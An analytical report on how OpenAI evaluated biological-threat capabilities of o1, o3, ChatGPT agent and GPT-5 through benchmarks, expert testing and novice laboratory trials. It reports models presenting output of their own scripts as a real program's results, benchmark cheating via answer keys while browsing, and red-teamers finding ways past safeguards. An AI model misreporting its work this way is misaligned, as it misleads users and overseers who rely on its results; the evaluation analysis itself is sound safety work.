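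OpenAI did not describe in July how it had cleaned up the o3 result, but a month later it described its method for ProtocolQA with browsing. It discards search results from a list of blocked websites, runs a classifier over the model's browsing records to flag cheating, and has people review everything the classifier flags. This method is more careful than any described in the earlier cards. Blocking a site might also remove legitimate laboratory advice and make the new score slightly too low, but access to an answer key would distort the score much more.

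The correction is hard to find from the original card. OpenAI added a section to the web version of the April card in 2026, but that version still contains the sentence that excludes o3 from the models below the median.

The comparison with the median expert also went in the opposite direction to the ratings, so it cannot be the reason for the change. In April, OpenAI had a model that appeared to beat the median expert, and rated it below High. In July, it had no model that appeared to do so, but applied the safeguards for High.

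### Why the confidence intervals are too narrow

The difference between 43% and 42% was never worth much. On a test of 108 questions, one point is about one question.

OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals with its scores, and since February 2025 it has warned that they can be too narrow. It calculates them with a bootstrap. The model attempts each question several times, and a program repeatedly resamples these attempts and records how much the total score changes. The intervals reflect random variation in the model's answers to the same questions, but not variation from the choice of questions.

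Suppose a test has ten questions, and a model always gets the same four right and the other six wrong. The score is 40% however often the program resamples the model's attempts, so the confidence interval has no width. But ten other questions on the same subject might have given 30% or 60%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it is worst for small tests and for questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right.

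If ProtocolQA's 108 questions are a sample of all the similar ones FutureHouse could have written, the standard error of a score *p* is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/108). For a score of 43% this is just under five points, so a 95% interval could be as wide as about 34% to 52%. The human median is also uncertain, because it is based on 19 people. Even if o3's score had been clean, these figures would not have been enough to conclude that it was better than the median scientist at troubleshooting.

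The narrow intervals are less misleading when OpenAI compares two models on the same questions, since the luck in choosing the questions affects both. They are most misleading in comparisons with a human score, which are the comparisons that might matter for the ratings.

Identical scores are more likely on a short test. OpenAI used 33 questions from Cloning Scenarios, so each was worth about three percentage points. In September 2024, four of the five models and versions it tested scored exactly 39.4%, and one critic wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong. That score is 13 right answers out of 33. Four results of 13 are still a coincidence, but a smaller one than the identical percentages make it seem.

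### Tests that no longer separate the models

In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that the long-form questions were reaching "a point of saturation", and it repeated this in February and April. A test is saturated when models already do so well that a better model scores hardly any higher, although OpenAI reports only that models exceed 20% on this one. It explained that model versions without safeguards seemed able to assemble the relevant information quite well, so further progress on the test would not add much to what OpenAI knew.

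The other tests have similar problems. OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that all models performed roughly the same on tacit knowledge, and the stated scores range only from 66.7% for GPT-4o in September 2024 to 72% for deep research in February 2025. On the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a published test of hazardous knowledge, o1 and o3-mini had already scored 86% when deep research scored 90%.

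A test can help OpenAI rule out a High rating only while models still fail it. If models pass one test after another, OpenAI will find it harder to rule out High, even for a model only slightly better than the last one.

OpenAI responded by making tests harder. It removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, adopted SecureBio's new virology format, and wrote TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online, which also addresses the risk that models saw the material in training. These changes make it harder to compare scores over time. Of the five tests in the GPT-5 card, only the long-form and tacit knowledge questions had appeared in the same form in OpenAI's September 2024 card, and scores on these two differ least between recent models.

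### The criticism of autumn 2024

The blog Planned Obsolescence published *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* a month after the release of o1-preview. The post argues that a written test supports the claim that a model cannot help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. For example, a model that cannot find the mistake in a written protocol is unlikely to be able to talk a beginner through a failed experiment, but a model that finds the mistake may or may not be able to.

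OpenAI had given three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins for laboratory help, and none met both conditions:

- On ProtocolQA, the final o1-preview scored 81%, and FutureHouse's experts had scored about 79% with the help of the internet. The test was probably easier than coaching a novice, but the model did not fail it. OpenAI did not mention the human score.
- On tacit knowledge, OpenAI gave no human score at all, so nobody could tell whether 69% was a failure. Written tests often contain faulty questions. In one well-known science test, only 74% of the questions had answers that experts did not dispute, so a score of 69% might already have matched the experts.
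- On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview did lag behind. It scored 39.4%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But FutureHouse had written the questions to measure help with professional research, and experts took 10 to 60 minutes over each, with software that the model did not have.

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave o1-preview and other models biology tools, including software for working with DNA. The models did better on one task with the tools, but the tools had no clear effect on their scores on the cloning questions.

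The post concluded that the tests could not settle whether o1-preview was High, perhaps not even for OpenAI, and it praised the company for publishing enough detail for outsiders to check.

The December card for o1 answered part of the criticism. OpenAI published human scores for the tacit knowledge test, which confirmed the suspicion by showing that every model, including GPT-4o, had beaten the median expert. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, its models did worse than scientists it had recruited. OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from the card, the only one of the original three tests on which the model had clearly done worse than experts.

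Another complaint was that OpenAI had run most of its tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. The final model scored several points higher on ProtocolQA. In December, OpenAI also ran most of its o1 tests on a near-final version, but judged that the results still applied because the later changes had mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formats.

Open-ended ProtocolQA comes closest to meeting both conditions. The experiment is common, the question already describes what went wrong, and the model only has to write down the fix. Coaching a beginner is harder in most ways, but a novice can try the first suggestion, report back and ask again. A model whose first answer is right 28% of the time might do much better over several tries, although wrong suggestions would waste the novice's time and materials.

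The human comparisons have a larger problem, which OpenAI did not fix in any later card. Apart from the unidentified average human in virology, they are all with specialists, but the High rating depends on how much a model helps novices. A model could score far below the median PhD scientist and still know much more than an undergraduate with a search engine. It could also outscore the scientist without helping the undergraduate, who might not understand its answers. To find out whether a model helped novices, OpenAI would have needed their scores on the same questions, with and without the model.

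OpenAI's study of GPT-4o tested people on an earlier set of long-form questions. Planned Obsolescence reports that novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with the internet and GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. A month later, OpenAI's card for o1-preview gave GPT-4o's own score on long-form questions as about 0%. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed the questions or the marking in between. If the two results are comparable, a model that fails a written test by itself can still more than double a novice's score on it.

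## Judgements by biosecurity experts and outside testers

Besides written tests, which measure how a model does alone on fixed questions, OpenAI gave its models to specialists and asked how much they helped. Some specialists compared a model's answers with those of human experts, and others used a model for hours or days. In July and August 2025 OpenAI also published assessments by SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied its virology questions. The specialists and SecureBio mostly found the models very useful to anyone with laboratory experience, but doubted that a beginner could complete the whole process with their help. The High level is about beginners, but none of these exercises included one.

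### Experts reading and using o1's answers

For the o1 system card of December 2024, OpenAI showed 46 biology experts pairs of answers, one from a model and one from a human expert, to its long-form questions about creating a biological threat. The evaluators picked the better answer for accuracy, ease of understanding, and ease of carrying out the procedure in a laboratory. OpenAI collected thousands of these comparisons across o1, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o.

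OpenAI drew the human answers at random from the three best that experts with internet access had written in its GPT-4o study, and formatted them so that differences in style would matter less. The version of o1 without safeguards won 75% of its comparisons on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. OpenAI described GPT-4o as competitive with the experts on all three.

But the evaluators judged only written answers. They rated how easy procedures would be to carry out without trying them, and a full, fluent answer with one wrong detail may read better than a terse correct one. GPT-4o's results are a reason for caution. In September OpenAI put GPT-4o's score on the long-form questions at about 0%, yet in December evaluators found its answers about as good as the experts'. If the questions were the same, either the human experts would also have scored badly on the rubric,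 or the evaluators missed omissions that the rubric penalised.

Six other biology experts answered long-form questions over a week, with o1 available for extended conversations. All six said it helped them significantly beyond what the internet offered and sped up their searches. Only two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. o1 also sometimes made things up or got details wrong. In its overview of the tests, OpenAI describes this exercise as a comparison of experts' performance with and without the model, but it published only the survey answers, not scores. The answers suggest that o1 mainly saved experts time, which fits a Medium rating.

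### Probing for novel threats

Under version 1 of the framework, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI asked Signature Science, which does national security work in the life sciences, to test for this. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts designed scenarios, worked through them with a version of the model without safeguards, and assessed the conversations against the framework's risk levels.

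Biosecurity experts assessed o1 in 34 scenarios and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. They found that it could pull together published literature on modifying and creating threats, but that it added little to existing resources for designing threats that were both novel and feasible.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported a similar exercise with deep research. None of its 31 scenarios reached High or Critical, but the experts saw a real improvement over o1. They said o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, while deep research could also connect scattered sources and apply the ideas in a new way. Deep research still could not give an answer they considered both novel and technically feasible.

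The written tests had shown the same improvement, since deep research was the first model to pass 20% on the idea stage of the long-form questions. But that improvement is barely relevant to OpenAI's warning in the same card, which was about novices and known threats.

In July, OpenAI reported only that the experts had rated none of the ChatGPT agent conversations Critical. It did not give the number of scenarios or say whether the experts had rated any High. Version 2 no longer counted help with milder novel threats as High, so readers can't tell whether the experts would have rated ChatGPT agent High under version 1.

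Ratings like these also depend on who gives them. In a parallel exercise on nuclear and radiological weapons, nine specialists learned the framework's risk levels, took a 20-question quiz on them, and then had 42 conversations with o1. They rated four of the conversations High. OpenAI sent these to additional experts, who lowered all four to Medium or Low. OpenAI required a second opinion only for ratings of High or above, so nobody would have corrected a Medium or Low rating that should have been higher.

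### An opinion on novices and deep research

OpenAI also consulted a different set of experts about deep research and asked them more directly about novices. These experts, who had access to the model with and without safeguards, concluded that the average novice would "not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat by the model's capabilities at the time.

OpenAI does not report how many experts took part or how long they spent, and describes their use of the model as limited. Because the experts based their view partly on test results that OpenAI showed them, their conclusion should count for less than an independent finding.

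A model that takes a novice halfway to a weapon has given meaningful help, which is what the High level requires, but has not fully enabled the novice. The experts could therefore be right even if OpenAI was also right that its models were on the cusp of High, and even if deep research had already reached it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Six days after OpenAI announced that o3 was below High, a study appeared that made the claim harder to accept. Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC had compared AI models with virologists on a new test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Chow reported the study in TIME, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) recorded it on 22 April as a credible risk, though no harm had yet occurred.

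Like the virology questions in OpenAI's cards, the test is about troubleshooting laboratory work. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a safety report on a later model. eWeek reported that experts with internet access scored 22.1%, the same figure OpenAI later gave for specialists on its harder virology questions. o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities.

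AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a newsletter post from July 2025, argues that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 and never explained why a model this good would not give novices meaningful help. The second criticism is fair, because OpenAI has published o3's test scores and its conclusion about the model, but not the reasoning that connects them.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, since o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. The virologists did worse because the questions were very hard, and few people know the answers to obscure problems outside their own experiments. Someone relying on o3 for this kind of advice would often get wrong answers and need some expertise to notice.

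### Seven experts and ChatGPT agent

For the ChatGPT agent system card in July, OpenAI invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They tried potentially dangerous biological tasks, then filled in a survey on how well the agent had done, how much it would help different kinds of user, and how it compared with other models and resources.

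The average success rating was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. This is an average of impressions, not the percentage of tasks completed. On questions about protocols, troubleshooting and specialist knowledge, the experts thought that the product performed on average like a specialist. They found it weaker when it had to act, for example by operating biological design software, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

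The experts thought that ChatGPT agent could help people significantly, above all graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might turn days of research into minutes. They were more doubtful that it would help inexperienced users, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology. These users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement, because the model made errors of detail that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

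An undergraduate with some biology closely matches the person described in OpenAI's definition of High. These experts still found OpenAI's old argument about hands-on skills convincing in July, after working with a product much more capable than o1.

Their remark about persistence weakens it, however. In its threat model, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would have to use the model for weeks or months. Someone with that much time might recover from several bad answers, and an expert who uses the product for an afternoon can't observe whether that happens.

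### SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team also tested the helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. They concluded that it was better than o3 on tasks where finding and combining many sources helps considerably, and roughly as good on other tasks. They thought this advantage gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

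SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent on selected questions from its written tests rather than the full sets. It picked hard questions, which o3 got right in at most three of ten attempts, and control questions, which o3 always answered correctly. On 15 hard questions and 10 controls from the Virology Capabilities Test, ChatGPT agent performed like o3, answering the controls correctly and failing the hard questions.

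ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on ten questions from World-Class Biology, a very difficult test that SecureBio built from the knowledge of highly experienced biologists. SecureBio chose questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Ten questions is a small sample. If ChatGPT agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also chosen the questions because o3 failed them, and if o3's average of 1.5 came from the same runs used to choose them, some of those failures may have been bad luck. The result is more convincing because SecureBio's other observations are consistent with it, and because a product built for searching the web ought to be better at searching the literature.

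SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent on ten questions each from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with high-risk human pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers general laboratory work. During testing, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long series of searches and began answering after a single step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long. It scored below o3 on these questions, probably because the product had changed. OpenAI does not report that SecureBio repeated the tests.

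SecureBio also set tasks that ChatGPT agent had to complete on a computer. It was nearly perfect at designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. On a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, it partly succeeded and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On a task with protein design software, it failed to install or run the program, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the program's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures. A novice might build weeks of work on a fabricated result that an experienced scientist might notice quickly.

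Two of SecureBio's virologists, with six and ten years of experience with highly pathogenic human viruses, then questioned ChatGPT agent for about ten hours. They found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, making obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a long request that combined background, experimental design and practical advice in one conversation. OpenAI's written tests could not have measured this ability because they ask one question at a time.

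### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5

SecureBio tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API and could run each test ten times. It assessed normal and helpful-only versions of the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The GPT-5 system card gives average scores for both versions and for human experts who answered questions selected for their specialities.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
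|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | Not given | 22.6% |
| The same, text-only questions | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% | Not given |

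SecureBio concluded that GPT-5 was about as capable as o3. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on the three multiple-choice tests and the same or slightly higher on World-Class Biology, where models write their own answers. The largest gap between the two normal models was on the pathogen test, where o3 scored nearly five points higher, although OpenAI treated only GPT-5 as High.

On the pathogen test, both helpful-only models scored more than ten points below the normal versions. SecureBio found that refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they cannot explain the gap. The extra training that removes refusals may also have reduced the models' ability, although the versions may have differed in other ways. Either way, testing only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated what the models could do on this test.

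Results on the computer-based tasks were similar. The helpful-only GPT-5 scored 0.825 out of 1 on a long task of designing DNA for virology work, and its o3 counterpart scored 0.830. GPT-5 scored 0.15 at programming a laboratory robot, while o3 and the human comparison group both scored 0.22. SecureBio's staff also questioned GPT-5 by hand and again found it broadly similar to o3. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused all the computer-based and long-form tasks.

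SecureBio is an outside tester but is not fully independent of OpenAI. It wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses and helped review OpenAI's threat model. In 2025 it also began licensing its tests to several leading AI developers, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the group's work by two of its directors. Its reports do not look slanted towards OpenAI, since SecureBio pointed out new dangers in ChatGPT agent and found none in GPT-5 beyond those of o3. However, readers have only OpenAI's summaries of these reports.

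Less is public about government testers' findings. The US and British AI institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the o1 system card. Both institutes also evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, but the only institute findings in its system card are the British ones about safeguards.

### Experts who attacked the safeguards

OpenAI employed many more specialists to find ways around its safeguards. Their results bear on whether OpenAI could safely release a model it treated as High, but they are poor evidence of what the model could do without those safeguards.

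Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous material out of ChatGPT agent before its release and submitted 179 sets of conversations. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was allowed.

Specialists who held or were studying for doctorates compared GPT-5 with o3 on requests about biological weapons and judged GPT-5's behaviour safer 60% of the time. In another exercise, 19 biologists with doctorates worked for about 380 hours in total and reported 46 possible ways past the safeguards. Three reports contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, and OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system would have blocked them.

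### What experts can judge, and where they disagree with the tests

Experts are good at identifying where a model saves time, what it leaves out and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A test score alone would not have shown that ChatGPT agent presented its own scripts as a program's results, or that its errors might delay a user by months. Experts can also try the whole product on a realistic job, whereas a written test breaks the job into separate questions.

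Expert judgements sometimes differ from the results of written tests. In the o1 system card, evaluators judging accuracy preferred o1's answers to those of good specialists three times in four, but o1 scored below the median scientist on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions. ProtocolQA requires a model to find one particular error, while an evaluator comparing two essays may reward the more complete one, so the marked test is probably the better guide to correctness.

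The disagreement went the other way with ChatGPT agent, whose scores on OpenAI's written tests had hardly changed while SecureBio saw new abilities in searching for and combining sources. SecureBio's finding is more believable here, because most of those tests did not measure these abilities. It also helps explain why OpenAI saw an increase in capability when the virology score had not changed.

Neither kind of evidence can show whether a novice would succeed. An expert knows which question to ask next and notices when an answer is wrong, so an expert's success with a model may depend on knowledge that a novice lacks. Experts might also underestimate the help, because they have forgotten how much a beginner gains from having basic terms and methods explained at any hour. The seven experts rated how much ChatGPT agent would help less experienced users, but nobody checked these predictions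 against such users.

Better laboratory evidence about the models would not settle the matter either. According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, the team has confirmed in real laboratories that AI-written protocols work. This shows that the instructions can be correct, but a beginner could still fail to follow them. Mueller and Donoughe, who make the tests, call the link between test scores and real-world risk "an open question".

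Comparison with experts has also become less informative. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, and found that they outscored every expert on its written tests. In the November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, the five leading models score within one percentage point of each other on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists assessing models that exceed all human experts as one of the field's pressing problems. Specialists can still report whether such a model is useful to them, but they will find it harder to tell when it is wrong.

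## Experiments that measured help to novices

Because the High rating depends on how much a model helps novices, the most direct evidence would be an experiment comparing novices with and without the model. OpenAI had published two such experiments before July 2025, when it first treated a product as High. Both used written questions, and they tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI's newer models had already surpassed.

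### GPT-4 and written answers

OpenAI published the first experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024, six weeks after version 1 of its framework. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet already did.

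The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. About half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks around different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three.

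Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The table gives the average gain from having the model. The first two measures use scales of 1 to 10.

| Measure | What it captured | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer included the key steps | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | Whether it included the practical detail those steps need | +0.82 | +0.41 |
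| Innovation | Whether the approach was new | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Time taken | Minutes per task | No saving | No saving |
| Difficulty | How hard participants found the task | No clear change | No clear change |

OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". The gain in completeness may come partly from longer answers, because GPT-4 writes at length and people often leave out details they have found.

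None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning large enough to be unlikely by chance. OpenAI compared the conditions separately for each measure, task and group, and a few of so many comparisons will appear significant by chance. It therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so if OpenAI counted them all, each had to meet a threshold of 0.1%. With 25 people per condition, a test that strict has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting smaller effects.

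The study was too small to show that GPT-4 made no difference. OpenAI noted that the gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction for multiple comparisons. It added that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but missing a real effect may be much worse in a test for danger.

Even with a larger study, OpenAI would have been unsure what size of gain mattered. It tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as worrying, but had no evidence that the danger began at 8. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the increases were again not statistically significant. The definition of High also requires "meaningful" help without giving a number.

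The students' results matter most for a High rating, and the study probably understated how much GPT-4 could help them. The students used the ordinary version, while the experts used a research version that did not refuse. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent time trying to get around the refusals. Even so, GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks. The students were older (median age 25) and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions about students in general.

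Written answers are only a proxy for laboratory work, as OpenAI acknowledged, because someone can list the right steps and still fail to carry them out. Participants in the study found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare, so OpenAI inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in the relevant sciences. If so, the study measured help with getting information, which was the smaller obstacle. The later GPT-4o study, in which novices' scores roughly doubled, had the same limitation.

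### Los Alamos and the move to the laboratory

On 10 July 2024 OpenAI announced a laboratory experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. OpenAI (2024) wrote that written tasks "do not fully capture the skills required" for laboratory work. Experts and novices would carry out and troubleshoot standard, harmless procedures, and OpenAI would measure how much GPT-4o improved their results. GPT-4o could take speech and images, so a beginner could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do. Los Alamos described the experiment as a test of experts' abilities.

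In December 2025, four months after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a High rating, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and o1, and five had only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein.

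Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. A final chemical check found the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. In groups this small, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the researchers said the study could not give statistically significant results. An expert also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do without expert help.

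In the pilot, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

This study probably came out of the 2024 plan. OpenAI supplied the models, two of its staff gave technical help, and one author had spoken for Los Alamos in the original announcement. But the published study included no experts and reported no results for GPT-4o. In a later announcement about the US national laboratories, OpenAI called the collaboration successful. The pilot tested o1, which OpenAI had rated Medium, and its results could not have informed the High decisions unless OpenAI saw them before publication.

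In June 2025 OpenAI still described laboratory studies with novices as research it was investing in. A month later it listed seven kinds of biology evaluation in the system card for ChatGPT agent, none of them a controlled trial with novices. The closest was the survey in which seven experts estimated how much the product would help less experienced users. OpenAI reported no such trial for GPT-5 either, and it reported no laboratory studies in either card, although SAG can ask for them. OpenAI may have had unpublished results, but they would have to have been inconclusive, because it wrote both times that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices.

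In December 2025, OpenAI published laboratory results from a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio that used GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. The project tested whether a model can propose better experiments, and it provides little evidence about whether a beginner could carry them out.

### The randomized trial of mid-2025 models

The first large laboratory trial was published in February 2026, seven months after the ChatGPT agent decision. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory run by Active Site, a research organisation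 in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goals but not the methods, and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences, including the one on the main measure, was statistically significant. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean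 that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

The trial had much less statistical power than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

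### What the trial says about the 2025 label

The trial's comparison is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because Hong and colleagues blocked the internet group from using any AI tool they knew of. The participants match OpenAI's novices less closely, since only half came from biological fields and about a fifth came from the humanities or other subjects outside science and engineering.

When the trial began, the available OpenAI models included o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, all of which OpenAI had rated below High. GPT-5 was available only from 7 August, for roughly the last two weeks, and Anthropic's and Google's models accounted for more than half of total usage. The trial therefore can't give a separate result for GPT-5, and Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models. But SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, so results obtained mostly with models of o3's generation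 are probably some evidence about GPT-5. They are weaker evidence about ChatGPT agent, which SecureBio found better at searching for and combining sources.

The trial supports OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices. It does not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because it does not rule out a 2.6-fold effect, which would be hard to dismiss. OpenAI has not said what multiple would count as meaningful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters tried to link a trial result to risk. They thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

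The trial was also harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants could not study outside their sessions and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might persist for much longer. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see techniques done and fits OpenAI's old argument about hands-on skill. But the organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practical know-how, and the internet group found it easier than expected. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials for it. Part of the barrier in 2025 was therefore bad information from the models, a problem that later models may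 not have.

### Why trials arrive after the release

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thought a shortage of skilled staff was the main reason nobody had done this sooner. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants before eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for major written biology tests.

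AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. On 25 February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were on the cusp of a High rating. If it had started an identical eight-week trial that day, with everything already prepared, the laboratory work would have ended on 22 April, six days after the release of o3, with the analysis still to do. If it had only begun preparing that day, it would have had no result until 2026.

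Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like theirs are not viable for every release. They recommended running a few large trials, identifying exactly where models help people, and building quick tests around those points. METR proposed running trials about twice a year to check whether companies still interpret the quick tests correctly. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows it to use deep dives for the same purpose, but OpenAI had not published a laboratory study of this kind when it decided on the High ratings.

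A company that relies on occasional trials has to choose its safeguards before the results arrive. METR's author argued that companies should build and test safeguards early, and tighten them if a trial finds that a model helps novices more than expected. This works when people use the model through the company's servers, but a company cannot add safeguards to a model after releasing its weights.

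If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, the warning remains useful after newer models come out, because a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much. A trial that finds little help becomes less reassuring with each new release.

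## The decisions to treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, it had published no trial that could show how much novices gained from its current models. It applied the safeguards for High to both. Both times it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but its reasons for acting differed between the two launches. On 5 August it also released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, and judged them to be below High.

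### July: small gains that add up

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's many-step web searches with a remote browser, in which it could click and type, and a terminal for running code. Its model came from the same family as o3. OpenAI explained the High decision in a single paragraph, which comes down to five steps:

1. OpenAI's previous models were already on the cusp of High.
2. ChatGPT agent is somewhat more capable than they are.
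3. Each recent gain may look minor by itself, but together "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".
4. OpenAI has no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent has crossed the threshold.
5. As a precaution, OpenAI applies the safeguards for High.

The third step addresses a weakness in comparing each release only with the last. Many small gains can add up to a large one without any single comparison showing a big improvement. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has a gap of this kind. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model it fine-tunes from one below High needs no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. A series of small changes could cross the threshold this way. The definition of High compares the model with the tools of 2021, so the size of the latest improvement should not matter, and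 the July reasoning fits that definition well.

But OpenAI claimed only that small steps can carry a model across the threshold, which is true of any threshold. It gave no reason to think that this step had done so, or that the time to act was this launch rather than the previous one.

The argument depends on one new measurement, the improvement in the second step. OpenAI did not say which result it meant. Scores on its written tests had barely moved since o3, so it was probably referring to SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent was better at tasks that depend on finding and combining sources. SecureBio had also found the agent more accurate than o3 at identifying which routes to harm took the least effort. These comparisons suggest that ChatGPT agent was closer to the threshold than o3, but nobody had measured how far o3 was from it.

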